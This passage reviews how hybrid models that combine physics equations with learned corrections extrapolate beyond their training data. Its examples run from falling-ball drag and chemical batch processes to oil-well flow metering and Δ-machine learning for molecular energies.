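The sigmoid and tanh activations are bounded, so a network built from them levels off. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that such a network with a single input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. The rate depends on the trained weights, and the theorem doesn't give the plateau's value. In Rocha and colleagues' x² test, the sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the function was only 9 at the edge of the data.

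*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) gives a practical example. Soil under a load keeps settling for years, and an engineer may have to predict the eventual settlement from early readings. Three networks that differed only in their activation function were trained on the first two years and used to predict settlement up to year 10. All three fitted the training data to within about 2 to 3 mm, but this accuracy did not indicate how they would extrapolate. The ReLU network predicted that settlement would keep growing in a straight line. The tanh and sigmoid networks predicted that it would nearly stop at 60 to 61 mm, which was 39% too low.

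A ReLU network will also level off if it contains layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded for every input. In their tests on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon levelled off, even on the straight line, where continuing the trend was correct. Normalisation therefore prevents enormous errors but can make a good extrapolation worse.

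### Learners that return to zero or to an average

A zero-mean Gaussian process, like Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term, usually fades to zero away from the data because of how it makes predictions. With such a process as the residual, the hybrid's prediction at a new point x is

f(x) + Σ wᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the training points xᵢ, the data determine the weights wᵢ, and the kernel k measures how similar two points are. A standard kernel is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the points and l is a length scale. It falls to 14% of its maximum at a distance of two length scales and to 1% at three, so far from the data the sum approaches zero and only the baseline f remains. Some other kernels, such as a linear one, don't decay with distance.

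Rozalén Sarmiento, Kochankovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* that fitting a zero-mean Gaussian process to the residual of a fixed physics model is mathematically identical to using a Gaussian process with that model as its mean. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the physics model, which helps only if the model still holds there. In their work on collisions between protons and neutrons, the baseline formulas become unreliable at high momentum. They therefore multiply each formula by k₀²/(k₀² + k²), where k is the momentum and k₀ is a fitted cutoff, so that the baseline also shrinks toward zero as momentum increases.

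Large networks often do something similar without being designed to. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and found that predictions drifted toward a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. In later layers, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals than familiar ones, so the network's fixed bias terms increasingly determined the output. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, were one exception.

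*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a related result for networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data. As inputs move farther from the data, a network's predictions for them approach the same value. The proof only covers the limit and does not describe any particular experiment.

For a residual trained on squared error, the best constant prediction is the average correction in the training data. That average is zero if the modeller first fitted the baseline by least squares with an adjustable offset. A network whose output drifted toward that average outside the training range would then return the hybrid to its baseline, much as a Gaussian process does.

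Rocha and colleagues argue that the findings of Xu and Kang apply to different networks and so need not contradict each other. Predictions grow in a straight line in networks with few inputs, no normalisation and an unbounded output. They drift toward a constant when inputs are high-dimensional, or when normalisation or the form of the output keeps values bounded. A residual for a single reactor or vehicle, with a handful of inputs, is usually closer to the first group. Rocha and colleagues add that drift can be more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a runaway one.

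### The terminal speed of the falling ball

The falling ball shows how much these differences can matter. The training data stop at 5 m/s, and the true terminal speed is 12.1 m/s. With the true drag coefficient of 0.2, the residual at the edge of the data is −1.25 m/s² and its slope is −0.5. Continuing it in a straight line gives

g(v) = −1.25 − 0.5(v − 5) = 1.25 − 0.5v

Adding the baseline, 9.8 − 0.2v, gives 11.05 − 0.7v, which reaches zero at 15.8 m/s. The same calculation for other continuations, and for the coefficient of 0.3875 that makes the residual smallest, gives these terminal speeds in m/s:

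| Residual above 5 m/s | Coefficient 0.2 (true) | Coefficient 0.3875 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues in a straight line | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Stays at its value at 5 m/s | 42.8 | 24.5 |
| Moves to its training average | 46.9 | 25.4 |
| Returns to zero | 49.0 | 25.3 |

All of the predictions are too high because the real drag curve keeps steepening and none of these continuations steepens. The straight line is by far the best because it keeps drag growing at the rate it had at the edge of the training range.

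A learner that continues the residual in a straight line also gives the same prediction for both coefficients. Changing the coefficient from k to k′ moves a term (k′ − k)v from the baseline to the residual. That term is linear in v, so the learner extrapolates it exactly and the sum of baseline and residual stays the same. If changing the parameter changed the baseline's curvature, this learner's predictions would also depend on the parameter value chosen.

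The split matters much more for the other three. If the residual stays at its edge value, the terminal speed is 5 + 7.55/k, where 7.55 m/s² is the measured acceleration at 5 m/s. The true coefficient therefore gives a much worse prediction than 0.3875 does. To get 12.1 m/s, the modeller would need a coefficient of 1.06, more than five times the true value. If the residual returns to zero, the coefficient would have to be 0.81. Both coefficients exceed the ball's true linear drag coefficient only because the baseline has to supply drag that the residual stops supplying.

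A real network would follow these rules only roughly. For example, if the last straight piece of a ReLU network joined the true values at 4 and 5 m/s, its slope would be slightly too shallow and the terminal speed would be 16.6 m/s, again for both coefficients. A sigmoid network might level off well past the edge value, as in the x² test. If it leveled off at twice the edge value, the terminal speed with the true coefficient would be 36.5 m/s.

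### When the physical parameters change

The ball example concerns one system at new speeds. *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2022) studies hybrids that must work for many systems of the same kind, each with its own physical parameters.

As in the models of Ye and colleagues, each system is described by its physical parameters and a few abstract numbers for the missing effect. An encoder network estimates both from a short recording. The known equations use the parameters and the residual uses the abstract numbers. A solver integrates the sum of the equations and the residual to forecast the system's behavior. Wehenkel and colleagues tested two ways of training such a model, APHYNITY and the hybrid autoencoder of Takeishi and Kalousis.

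They used three simulated systems. As in Takeishi's tests, the baseline for a damped pendulum lacked friction, and the baseline for a reaction–diffusion system contained only diffusion. The third system was an RLC circuit (a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor), and its baseline lacked the resistance. The test systems had physical parameters outside the training range, but the parameter of the missing effect stayed within it. Each pendulum recording lasted 5 seconds, and the model had to forecast the next 15.

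APHYNITY predicted well for systems like those in training and badly for the shifted ones. On the reaction–diffusion system, its squared error rose about fifty-fold. The hybrid autoencoder also had large errors after the shift.

The encoder failed. It had learned from data alone to estimate a pendulum's frequency from a recording, and every training recording came from a pendulum with a frequency between 1.5 and 3.1. The pendulum equation is also valid at lower frequencies, but the encoder estimated the frequencies of slower pendulums wrongly, and those estimates were the equation's input.

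Wehenkel and colleagues propose a remedy called expert augmentation, which uses the hybrid to produce its own extra training data:

1. Train the hybrid in the usual way.
2. Choose a wider range of physical parameters that should include the systems of interest.
3. Draw parameters from that range, take the description of the missing effect from real recordings, and simulate new recordings with the hybrid.
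4. Freeze the residual and retrain the encoder on the real and simulated recordings together.

The encoder gets a direct lesson from the simulated recordings, because the modeller knows which parameters produced them. These are APHYNITY's squared errors, averaged on a logarithmic scale over ten runs:

| System | Shift in physical parameters | In range | After shift | After shift, with augmentation |
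|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | Frequency from 1.5–3.1 to 0.5–1.5 | 0.067 | 0.41 | 0.037 |
| RLC circuit | Inductance from 1–3 to 3–5, capacitance from 0.5–1.5 to 1–2.5 | 0.0018 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Reaction–diffusion | First diffusion coefficient from 0.001–0.002 to 0.002–0.004, second also changed | 0.055 | 2.7 | 0.055 |

Augmentation cut the hybrid autoencoder's post-shift error from 0.30 to 0.045 on the pendulum and from 2.5 to 0.030 on the reaction–diffusion system. Wehenkel and colleagues describe the largest reduction as about 100-fold.

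The circuit was the exception. Augmentation reduced APHYNITY's error by less than half and left the autoencoder's slightly higher. Wehenkel and colleagues think the circuit's parameters are hard to identify from a recording, so the learned model was never accurate enough to generate good examples. Another reason may be that the missing resistance term is divided by the value of another component, and that value changes in the test. The correction therefore depends on the physical parameters as well as on the resistance.

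The whole method assumes that the learned interaction between the baseline and the missing effect stays correct throughout the wider range. If it doesn't, the encoder learns from incorrect simulated recordings. Wehenkel and colleagues call this assumption strong and acknowledge that they can't guarantee it, because the residual has also learned only from the training data.

The pendulum test made this assumption easy to satisfy. Every pendulum started at rest from an angle of at most 90 degrees, so the slower test pendulums swung at angles and speeds that the training set already covered. Friction at a given speed also did not depend on the frequency. The residual therefore hardly had to extrapolate in angle or speed, and the test is better evidence about repairing an encoder than about residuals in new conditions.

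Wehenkel and colleagues also shifted the missing effect, for example by training with friction coefficients from 0 to 0.3 and testing with coefficients from 0.3 to 0.6. The augmented models still did much better than the ordinary ones, but the advantage shrank as the shift in friction grew.

The last test used 21 videos of a real double pendulum, a chaotic system in which one arm hangs from another. Each video lasted about 40 seconds, during which the pendulum gradually lost energy. Wehenkel and colleagues trained on the last 16 seconds, when it moved slowly, and tested on the first 12, when it moved fast, so here the residual did have to work at speeds outside its training range. The encoder inferred the starting speeds of both arms from a tenth of a second or less of motion, and the hybrid then predicted the angles over a 0.2-second window.

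On the test data, augmented APHYNITY had lower errors than the frictionless equations alone, a purely learned model and ordinary APHYNITY, and its estimates of the starting speeds were up to twice as accurate. This is the most realistic evidence in the study, although it comes from three training runs and very short forecasts. The researchers also chose the wider range of speeds after looking at the speeds in the whole dataset, including the test data. An engineer who doesn't know what conditions to expect would have to guess the range, and might choose one too narrow to cover those conditions or so wide that the encoder becomes less accurate on ordinary cases.

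### When a residual should extrapolate

A residual can extrapolate if the missing effect keeps the same form outside the data and the learner can represent that form. Rocha and colleagues add that the data must also determine which of the functions the learner can represent is correct. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero continues |x| almost perfectly, because the function consists of two straight lines and the training data covers part of each. The network could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data covering only three of them would not determine where the other forty-seven go.

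Even when the modeller knows the form of an effect, it is hard to choose a network that extrapolates it well. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function, but a four-layer network with the same units did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sub-networks of different depths, which reduced the extrapolation error on a sine wave from 1.17 to 0.08 but raised it on a tanh curve from 0.002 to 0.008.

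Giving the residual the right variables is often easier. If the falling-ball network receives v² instead of v, the missing drag is a straight line in its input, and a ReLU network can continue it correctly to 12.1 m/s. The true coefficient does matter here, because with 0.3875 the residual also has to cancel some surplus linear drag, which is curved as a function of v², and a straight continuation gives 13.0 m/s. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* applies the same idea to the sine function by supplying sin x and cos x as inputs. Every new x then lands on a circle that the training data already cover, so the network only has to interpolate. But those inputs would be a poor choice if the data had come from the polynomial, and the two functions cannot be told apart within the training window.

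A relevant variable can also be missing from the residual's inputs. The residual trained in ordinary air failed in thin air because air density was not one of its inputs. Adding density would help only if the training data included air of different densities, or if the modeller built in the rule that drag is proportional to density.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Chemistry-Informed Neural Network (PCINN) for Real-Time Spatial-ALD Coverage Prediction*, simulated a coating process in which a surface moves past jets of reactive gas. In their model, a network estimates the gas concentration near the surface, and known reaction equations convert that concentration and the exposure time into coverage. The equations improved extrapolation to new exposure times because they describe the effect of exposure time explicitly. They should help less when a change in gas flow alters the concentration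 near the surface, because the network has to estimate that concentration from data. The simulated data came from the same reaction equations as the baseline, so a real process would probably be less favourable to the baseline.

Finally, a hybrid can extrapolate well even with a poor residual if the baseline accounts for nearly all of the answer. Some modellers enforce this. *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor* (2026) describes a network that solves equations for parameter values beyond those it was first trained on. A simple polynomial extends the earlier solutions, and the network can adjust the result only by

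α · tanh(Δ)

where Δ is the network's raw output. The correction can never exceed α in either direction, however large Δ becomes.

A cap of this kind limits how much a residual can improve predictions as well as how much it can worsen them. If the correction to the falling ball could not exceed 1.25 m/s², the largest value in the training data, the hybrid with the true coefficient would predict a terminal speed between 42.8 and 55.3 m/s. The correction required at 12.1 m/s is −7.4 m/s², about three quarters of the acceleration due to gravity.

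## Simple and flexible corrections in process engineering

A modeller can also restrain a correction by using a linear formula instead of a neural network. The choice matters in chemical plants, where a new batch rarely follows the same course as earlier ones. *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and flexible corrections on a crystallizer that the Technical University of Denmark uses for teaching.

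An operator loads the tank with 150 to 200 kg of solution that is about half citric acid by weight, lowers the pressure to about 0.15 bar and heats the tank with steam. Water evaporates until the acid crystallises. The liquid foams and can overflow, so the operator keeps adjusting the steam, vacuum and stirring, and every batch runs differently. Villumsen and colleagues had data from seven batches.

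Their baseline contains a formula for evaporation and one for heating:

evaporation rate = k · (p(T) · x − p_vessel)

heat input = U · (T_steam − T)

Here T is the temperature of the liquid, p(T) the vapour pressure of pure water at that temperature, x the fraction of molecules that are water, and p_vessel the pressure in the tank. The constants k and U come from the data. Villumsen and colleagues changed this baseline in four ways:

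- **Linear correction:** multiply the formulas by linear functions of T and x.
- **Neural correction:** multiply them by the output of a small network with the same two inputs.
- **Learned sub-relations:** keep the formulas, but replace the textbook relations for vapour pressure and steam temperature with fitted polynomials.
- **Full network:** replace the formulas themselves with a network.

The two corrections are multiplicative, so they preserve some of the physics. Whatever the correction factor, the predicted evaporation still stops when the water's vapour pressure equals the pressure in the tank, which a full network would not guarantee.

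### Holding out whole batches

Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into parts, trains on all but one and tests on the part left out. If different parts contain measurements from the same batch, the model may only have to fill in a temperature between two others recorded minutes apart, which makes the score too favourable. The score is also too favourable if the modeller both chooses the network's size with it and reports it as the test result, because the chosen size will partly reflect a chance fit to those data.

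Villumsen and colleagues avoided both problems with a nested procedure:

1. Set one batch aside.
2. Leave out each of the other six in turn to compare network sizes and other settings.
3. Retrain the best version on all six and predict the course of the batch set aside.
4. Repeat until every batch has been the test once.

The loss in the table combines the errors in temperature and mass, each relative to a typical value (70 °C and 120 kg), and is multiplied by 100. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the seven test batches. R² is the share of the variation that the model explains, and a negative value means the model's predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

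| Model | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out R² for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Baseline with published citric acid data | 4.82 | 3.42 ± 1.09 | below 0 |
| Linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 | 0.54 |
| Learned sub-relations | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 | below 0 |
| Full network | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 | 0.27 |

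The linear correction did almost as well on new batches as on the training batches. The neural correction fitted the training data slightly better but did worse on new batches, although its average loss there was still 32% below the baseline's. It was also much less consistent, with large errors on some batches. The full network had by far the lowest training loss but lost most of that advantage on new batches.

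However, seven batches is a small sample. Dividing each standard deviation by √7 gives a rough standard error of 0.38 for the baseline, 0.23 for the linear correction and 0.74 for the neural correction. The linear correction beat the baseline by 1.44, which is unlikely to be chance, but it beat the neural correction by only 0.39, which could be chance. The two corrections also used different fitting algorithms. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a linear correction beats no correction than that it beats a neural one.

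The learned sub-relations had four times the baseline's loss even though a polynomial is less flexible than a neural network, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the ranking. Villumsen and colleagues think that the nonlinear equations around the polynomials amplified small fitting errors. The subtraction in the evaporation formula probably made this worse. Suppose that p(T) · x is 0.20 bar and the tank is at 0.15 bar, a difference of 0.05 bar. If the learned vapour pressure is 10% too high, the difference becomes 0.07 bar and evaporation is 40% too fast, whereas a 10% error in a multiplicative correction changes evaporation by only 10%. The sub-relation model did about as well as the neural correction when it kept the evaporation formula and learned only the heat input.

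The useful prediction for the operator is when crystals will appear, which happened 45 to 90 minutes after the first sample. Crystals form only once the concentration exceeds saturation by some margin, which Villumsen and colleagues estimated from the training batches at 3.8% by weight on average. The linear correction cut the loss on temperature and mass by 43%, but it reduced the root-mean-square error in the onset time by less than two minutes, from 8.6 minutes for the purely mechanistic model to 6.7 minutes for the hybrid. In one batch, crystals formed late and at a low temperature, where the margin apparently no longer applied, so a better model of evaporation would not have corrected the prediction.

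It is also unclear how far these tests went beyond the training range. Starting conditions and pressures differed between batches, but the tank and acid were the same, and a held-out batch can lie partly or wholly within the range of the other six. The results probably mix interpolation with modest extrapolation.

### When the baseline is already nearly right

Oil producers often estimate a well's flow from pressures, temperatures and a valve's position, which is called virtual flow metering. In *When is gray-box modeling advantageous for virtual flow metering?*, Hotvedt, Grimstad and colleagues tested hybrids for this task on a simulated valve, so they knew exactly what the physics baseline got wrong. In the simulator, each equal step in the valve's opening enlarged the flow area by the same percentage. The baseline assumed that the area grew linearly with the opening, and it also used simpler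 flow equations.

One hybrid was additive, with a ReLU network correcting the predicted flow. In the other, the network could only rescale the flow area. The models trained on the first part of a reservoir's life and predicted the rest, in two scenarios. In the first scenario, the pressure fell and the operator opened the valve in steps to keep production up. In the second, the valve stayed fully open while the ratio of gas to oil rose steadily from 200 to 1,000. The tests went beyond the training range. In the second scenario, for example, the ratio had only reached about 680 when the test period began.

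| Mean absolute error in the test period | Valve opened in steps | Valve fully open, rising gas |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.7 | 1.6 |
| Additive hybrid | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Hybrid with learned flow area | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Network alone | 2.8 | 12.7 |

The additive hybrid had a tenth of the baseline's error in the first scenario and more than five times its error in the second. With the valve fully open, the area formula is off by a constant factor, which the baseline's adjustable coefficient can absorb. The network then had little to correct and mostly added error. The hybrid with the narrower correction was not the best in either scenario, but its error never exceeded 4.3.

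Even with full knowledge of the simulator, Hotvedt and colleagues could not tell in advance which model would perform best. They expected the learned flow area to do best in the first scenario because it addressed the baseline's known flaw, but the additive hybrid did better. Reserving the last 600 observations before the test period for choosing between models did work. In the second scenario, the additive hybrid's error on those observations was 4.9, against 2.0 for the baseline, so a modeller would have rightly dropped the correction. This is the same precaution as holding out whole batches, and it works only if conditions keep drifting in the same direction. The data were also noise-free, unlike data from real wells.

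### Correcting the equation instead of the answer

In the corrective source term approach (CoSTA), the network adds a term to the baseline's equation, and a solver then solves the corrected equation. *Deep neural network enabled corrective source term approach to hybrid analysis* (Blakseth, Rasheed and colleagues, 2021) tested it on heat spreading along a one-metre rod, with a baseline that omitted a heat source inside the rod. At each time step, the baseline first predicts the temperatures along the rod. The network takes these as input and returns a source term, and the solver repeats the step with that term included. The network was trained on single steps but tested online over 5,000 consecutive steps.

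Blakseth and colleagues wrote four temperature histories as formulas, each with an adjustable number α, and calculated the heat source each would require. They trained on 16 values of α between 0.1 and 2.0, and tested extrapolation on each history at α = −0.5 and 2.5, for eight cases in total. The hybrid was qualitatively wrong in only one case and generally did much better than either the baseline or a network alone.

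However, the network's inputs are temperatures and not α, and in half of these cases the temperatures hardly left the training range. One history is

T = 1 + sin(2πt + α) · cos(2πx)

where x is the position along the rod. Changing α only starts the same oscillation at a different moment, so the training data already contained every temperature profile in the test. In another history, the temperature is √(t + α + 1) plus a fixed function of x, so it depends on t and α only through their sum. Training covered sums from 0.1 to 7. A five-second test with α = −0.5 is outside that range for its first 0.6 seconds, and one with α = 2.5 for its last half second.

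The other two histories do test extrapolation. The first, T = t + ½αx², requires a uniform source of 1 − α, which lay between −1.0 and 0.9 in training and was 1.5 and −1.5 in the tests. The hybrid stayed qualitatively correct in both tests. The source is linear in α, which suits the ReLU-like network that Blakseth and colleagues used. In the second history, the source is proportional to α. The hybrid beat the other models at α = 2.5, but all three models failed at α = −0.5, where the source had the opposite sign from every training example. The hybrid therefore passed three of the four tests that were clearly outside the training range.

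Blakseth and colleagues also ran tests in which the baseline included the correct heat source, so that only small numerical errors remained. Outside the training range, the hybrid was about as accurate as the baseline. Unlike the network in the fully open valve case, the learned correction did not noticeably reduce accuracy when there was little to correct.

Blakseth, Rasheed and colleagues (2022), in *Combining physics-based and data-driven techniques for reliable hybrid analysis and modeling*, prove that for any error in a linear baseline of this kind, some source term removes it completely. As with any additive hybrid, this doesn't mean that a trained network will find that term in new conditions, and they treat that as a separate claim.

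### Reactors and cell cultures

Van Can, Hellinga and colleagues (1996) made the oldest direct comparison of hybrid structures in *Strategy for dynamic process modeling based on neural networks in macroscopic balances*, using real experiments on a pressure vessel. One hybrid had a network inside the balance equations, and the other had a network alongside the physical model, correcting its output. The hybrid with the network inside the equations extrapolated reliably, while the other extrapolated poorly. They argue that a network inside the equations needs data only on the poorly known term, because the well-known terms provide the extrapolation. Sansana, Rendall and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Modeling for Extrapolation and Transfer Learning in the Chemical Processing Industries*, also found that networks inside the equations extrapolated better on a simulated biodiesel plant.

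Later work applied the same design to an enzyme reaction that converts penicillin G. *Understanding and applying the extrapolation properties of serial gray-box models* (Van Can, Te Braake and colleagues, 1998) used it to model the effect of acidity, and linked different types of extrapolation to different parts of the hybrid. *An efficient model development strategy for bioprocesses based on neural networks* (Van Can, 1999) trained on batches at constant temperature and tested on batches in which the temperature varied. The hybrid predicted the test batches reliably, but a purely learned model did not, and a mechanistic model did so only after more chemical knowledge was added.

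The temperatures varied over time in a new pattern. But if a network estimates the reaction rate from the current temperature and concentrations, its training data only needs to include similar values, in any order. The test therefore probably required little extrapolation from the network itself. This design saves experiments, but the test is weak evidence about how a learned correction behaves outside its training data.

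*Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes a more recent test on hamster cells that produce antibodies. The modellers trained on runs that yielded less than 580 milligrams of antibody per litre and tested on runs that yielded more. The hybrid's error rose by 5 to 10%, compared with 50 to 80% for partial least squares, a standard statistical method. Although the outputs were outside the training range, the inputs to the learned part may have stayed within it, because a culture can reach a higher concentration simply by having more cells or producing for longer, and the mass balances account for both.

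A comparison of learners supports the same conclusion. The modellers tried three kinds inside the hybrid and found no significant difference in how well they predicted. One was a random forest, which averages training values and so can never return a rate higher than the highest in its training data. If it also predicted the high-yield runs as well as the other learners did, those runs probably didn't require rates outside the training range.

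Flexible corrections to a model's output have also succeeded on real cultures. In *Advancing hybrid modeling of Saccharomyces cerevisiae fermentation with mixed carbon sources*, a network with a memory of earlier steps corrects a mechanistic model of yeast growth. The mechanistic model underestimates glucose early on, when sucrose breaks down and releases more of it. The network largely corrected this error in test runs under new conditions. The mechanistic model made the same error in the training and test runs, so a correction learned in training could carry over to the test runs.

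Larger changes may require new data. The hybrid model in *On the Prediction of pDNA Productivity Across Diverse Bioprocesses* predicted bacterial production of plasmid DNA in a wide range of unseen batch conditions. The modellers retrained it on some data from the new process when they moved to a new strain or from batch to fed-batch operation, but this took far less data than training a new model would have.

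Some reported extrapolation barely goes beyond the training conditions. *Multi-Scale Hybrid Modeling to Predict Cell Culture Process With Metabolic Phase Transitions* uses "extrapolation" for predicting one replicate of an experiment after training on the remaining datasets. A replicate repeats the conditions of other runs by design, so a good prediction mainly shows that the model can handle ordinary variation between runs.

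### Mapping where a hybrid is valid

Engineers can check whether a hybrid model is extrapolating before they rely on it. Kahrs and Marquardt developed two such checks in *Bewertung und iterative Verbesserung von rigoros-empirischen Hybridmodellen* and tested them on a simulated plant that makes ethylene glycol from ethylene oxide and water. Their hybrid model used three networks to estimate the reaction rates from the concentrations in the reactor, and known equations for everything else.

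One check uses the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. Kahrs and Marquardt computed a hull for each of the three networks' inputs and treated the hybrid as valid only where all three sets of inputs were inside their hulls. The other check calculates a confidence interval for the prediction, which also reflects how densely the data fill the region.

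All 50 training points came from a plant whose separator, the unit that recovers unreacted material, ran at 335 K. The hybrid still predicted accurately at other separator temperatures, because the reactor concentrations stayed within the hulls. Changes in the feed soon pushed the concentrations outside the hulls, so when the feed changed, the hybrid was valid only near the original data.

This approach permits less extrapolation for an additive hybrid. If the residual takes all the baseline's inputs, its hull is the original training range, so the baseline does not enlarge the region where the check allows the hybrid to operate. For the falling ball, the check would reject any speed above 5 m/s. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore suggest giving an additive correction only a few inputs, chosen using physical knowledge.

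Kahrs and Marquardt used the hulls as limits in a search for a better operating point. The first search raised the yield from 42.8% to 47.7%, with the separator at 350 K, 15 degrees above its temperature in the training data. They then added measurements near the new operating point, retrained the hybrid and searched again, which raised the yield to 55.2%. The method extends the training range step by step in the direction the optimiser moves, so the networks never have to extrapolate far.

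Both checks assume that the physical equations are correct, so neither will reveal a baseline that fails in new conditions. A convex hull can also enclose large regions with no data. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis* proposes looking for such regions first and, if there are any, replacing the hull with a classifier that learns the shape of the data.

Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023) use a classifier of this kind in *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*. It fades out an additive correction in unfamiliar conditions, so that the controller of a simulated column uses the baseline alone. Whether that is safer depends on the baseline. In the oil-well tests, dropping the additive correction would have helped when the valve was fully open but done great harm when the operator was opening it in steps.

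## Learned corrections to cheap chemistry calculations

Chemists use additive hybrids to predict the energies of molecules. These energies determine what shapes molecules take, which reactions release heat and how fast reactions run. Chemists can calculate them by solving the equations of quantum mechanics at different levels of accuracy. The coupled-cluster method CCSD(T), the usual standard for accuracy, takes computing time proportional to the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. A semiempirical method simplifies the equations and compensates with fitted constants. It may take only seconds, but its errors are often several kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Chemists aim for errors below 1 kcal/mol because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes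 the predicted rate about fivefold.

Δ-machine learning computes a molecule's energy with the cheap method and learns only the difference from the expensive one. Ramakrishnan, Rupp and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations*, gave the approach its general form:

E_expensive ≈ E_cheap(R) + Σ αᵢ · k(R, Rᵢ)

Here R describes the molecule's atoms and their positions, and the sum runs over the training molecules Rᵢ, each with a fitted weight αᵢ. With the kernel k = exp(−|R − Rᵢ|/σ), the sum has the same form as the Gaussian-process correction described earlier, so for a molecule unlike any in the training set, the model returns the approximate method's answer.

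### Why the difference is easier to learn

The semiempirical method PM7 needs little computation and already accounts for most of a molecule's energy. The most stable molecule with the formula C₇H₁₀O₂ releases 1,933.5 kcal/mol when it forms from separate atoms. PM7's average error for molecules with this formula is 6.4 kcal/mol, or about 0.3% of that. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference is usually smaller than the energy itself and "possibly also smoother", meaning that it changes more gradually from one molecule to the next.

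The smoothness of a baseline's error can matter more than its size, because a large error that is nearly the same for every molecule takes few examples to learn. In a preliminary test, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used 1,000 training molecules and two different baselines to predict the energy of each molecule's highest occupied electron level. The cruder baseline, ZINDO, had an average error of 0.78 electronvolts, which the correction reduced to 0.23. The more sophisticated one, PBE0, started with an error of more than 2 electronvolts, which the correction reduced to less than 0.1.

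*OrbitAll* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a more recent dataset. Total energies are widely spread across chemical species, while the differences from a semiempirical baseline form sharper peaks that line up better across species. *Machine Learning, Quantum Mechanics, and Chemical Compound Space* (2015) states the underlying assumption that the fast approximate method and the slower, more accurate one rank molecules in roughly the same order. A baseline can satisfy this assumption even if its absolute values are far off.

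### The first large tests

The main test in 2015 used 6,095 molecules with the formula C₇H₁₀O₂. The target was G4MP2, an expensive method about as accurate as experiment. PM7 was the cheapest baseline. The other two, PBE and B3LYP, were versions of density functional theory (DFT), which is slower than semiempirical methods and usually more accurate. These are the average errors on molecules outside the training set, in kcal/mol:

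| Training molecules | PM7 baseline | PBE baseline | B3LYP baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline alone) | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In a closely related test on the same molecules, all the corrected methods beat a model that learned the whole energy without a baseline. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also refitted PM7's constants to as many as 128 of the molecules. This gave the correction a better starting point, but the advantage disappeared once the correction was trained on more than 1,000 molecules. Apparently, PM7's equations could not represent the missing energy with any choice of constants.

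They then used PM7 to predict B3LYP energies for about 134,000 organic molecules. PM7's average error was 7.2 kcal/mol. A learned correction reduced it to 4.8 with 1,000 training molecules and 3.0 with 10,000. The test set was much larger than the training set, but both were drawn at random from the same collection, in which no molecule has more than nine atoms other than hydrogen. The result is therefore good evidence that the correction can interpolate from few examples, but it provides little evidence about larger molecules.

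### Current methods and new reactions

A later method, AIQM2, replaces the kernel sum with neural networks. Chen and Dral (2025), in *AIQM2*, write its energy as

E = E_GFN2-xTB* + E_network + E_dispersion

The baseline is the semiempirical method GFN2-xTB without its dispersion term. Dispersion is a weak attraction between atoms that acts even at a distance, and AIQM2 adds it back with a separate formula. The network term is the average output of eight networks. Chen and Dral first trained them on the difference between DFT and the baseline, then adjusted them with a smaller set of coupled-cluster energies.

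Chen and Dral applied AIQM2, without retraining, to a reaction that can end in either of two products. The GFN2-xTB baseline alone was wrong by more than 25 kcal/mol on the products' energies and missed one of the two transition states, the high-energy arrangements that a reaction passes through. With AIQM2, they found both. Its two barriers were within 1.6 kcal/mol of the coupled-cluster values, and its two reaction energies were within 2.1 kcal/mol. The correction was useful even though the baseline's error was large.

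AIQM2 also estimates its uncertainty from the spread of its eight networks' predictions. Chen and Dral count a prediction as reliable if the spread is below 0.36 kcal/mol. For this reaction the spread was between 1.7 and 2.5 kcal/mol, about five to seven times the threshold. A chemist who followed the rule strictly would have rejected all four predictions, though they were fairly accurate.

With AIQM2, Chen and Dral simulated 1,000 courses of the reaction in about 100 processor-hours. They estimate that the DFT method used in an earlier study would have needed 160 processor-years. Their simulations changed the predicted ratio of the two products from 1:10 to 1:52. The coupled-cluster checks covered only a few points along the reaction, so the new ratio also depends on AIQM2's accuracy between those points. *Systematically improved potential energy surfaces via sinNN models and sparse grid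 sampling* (2025) notes that researchers have explored AIQM2 less in regions far from molecules' resting shapes.

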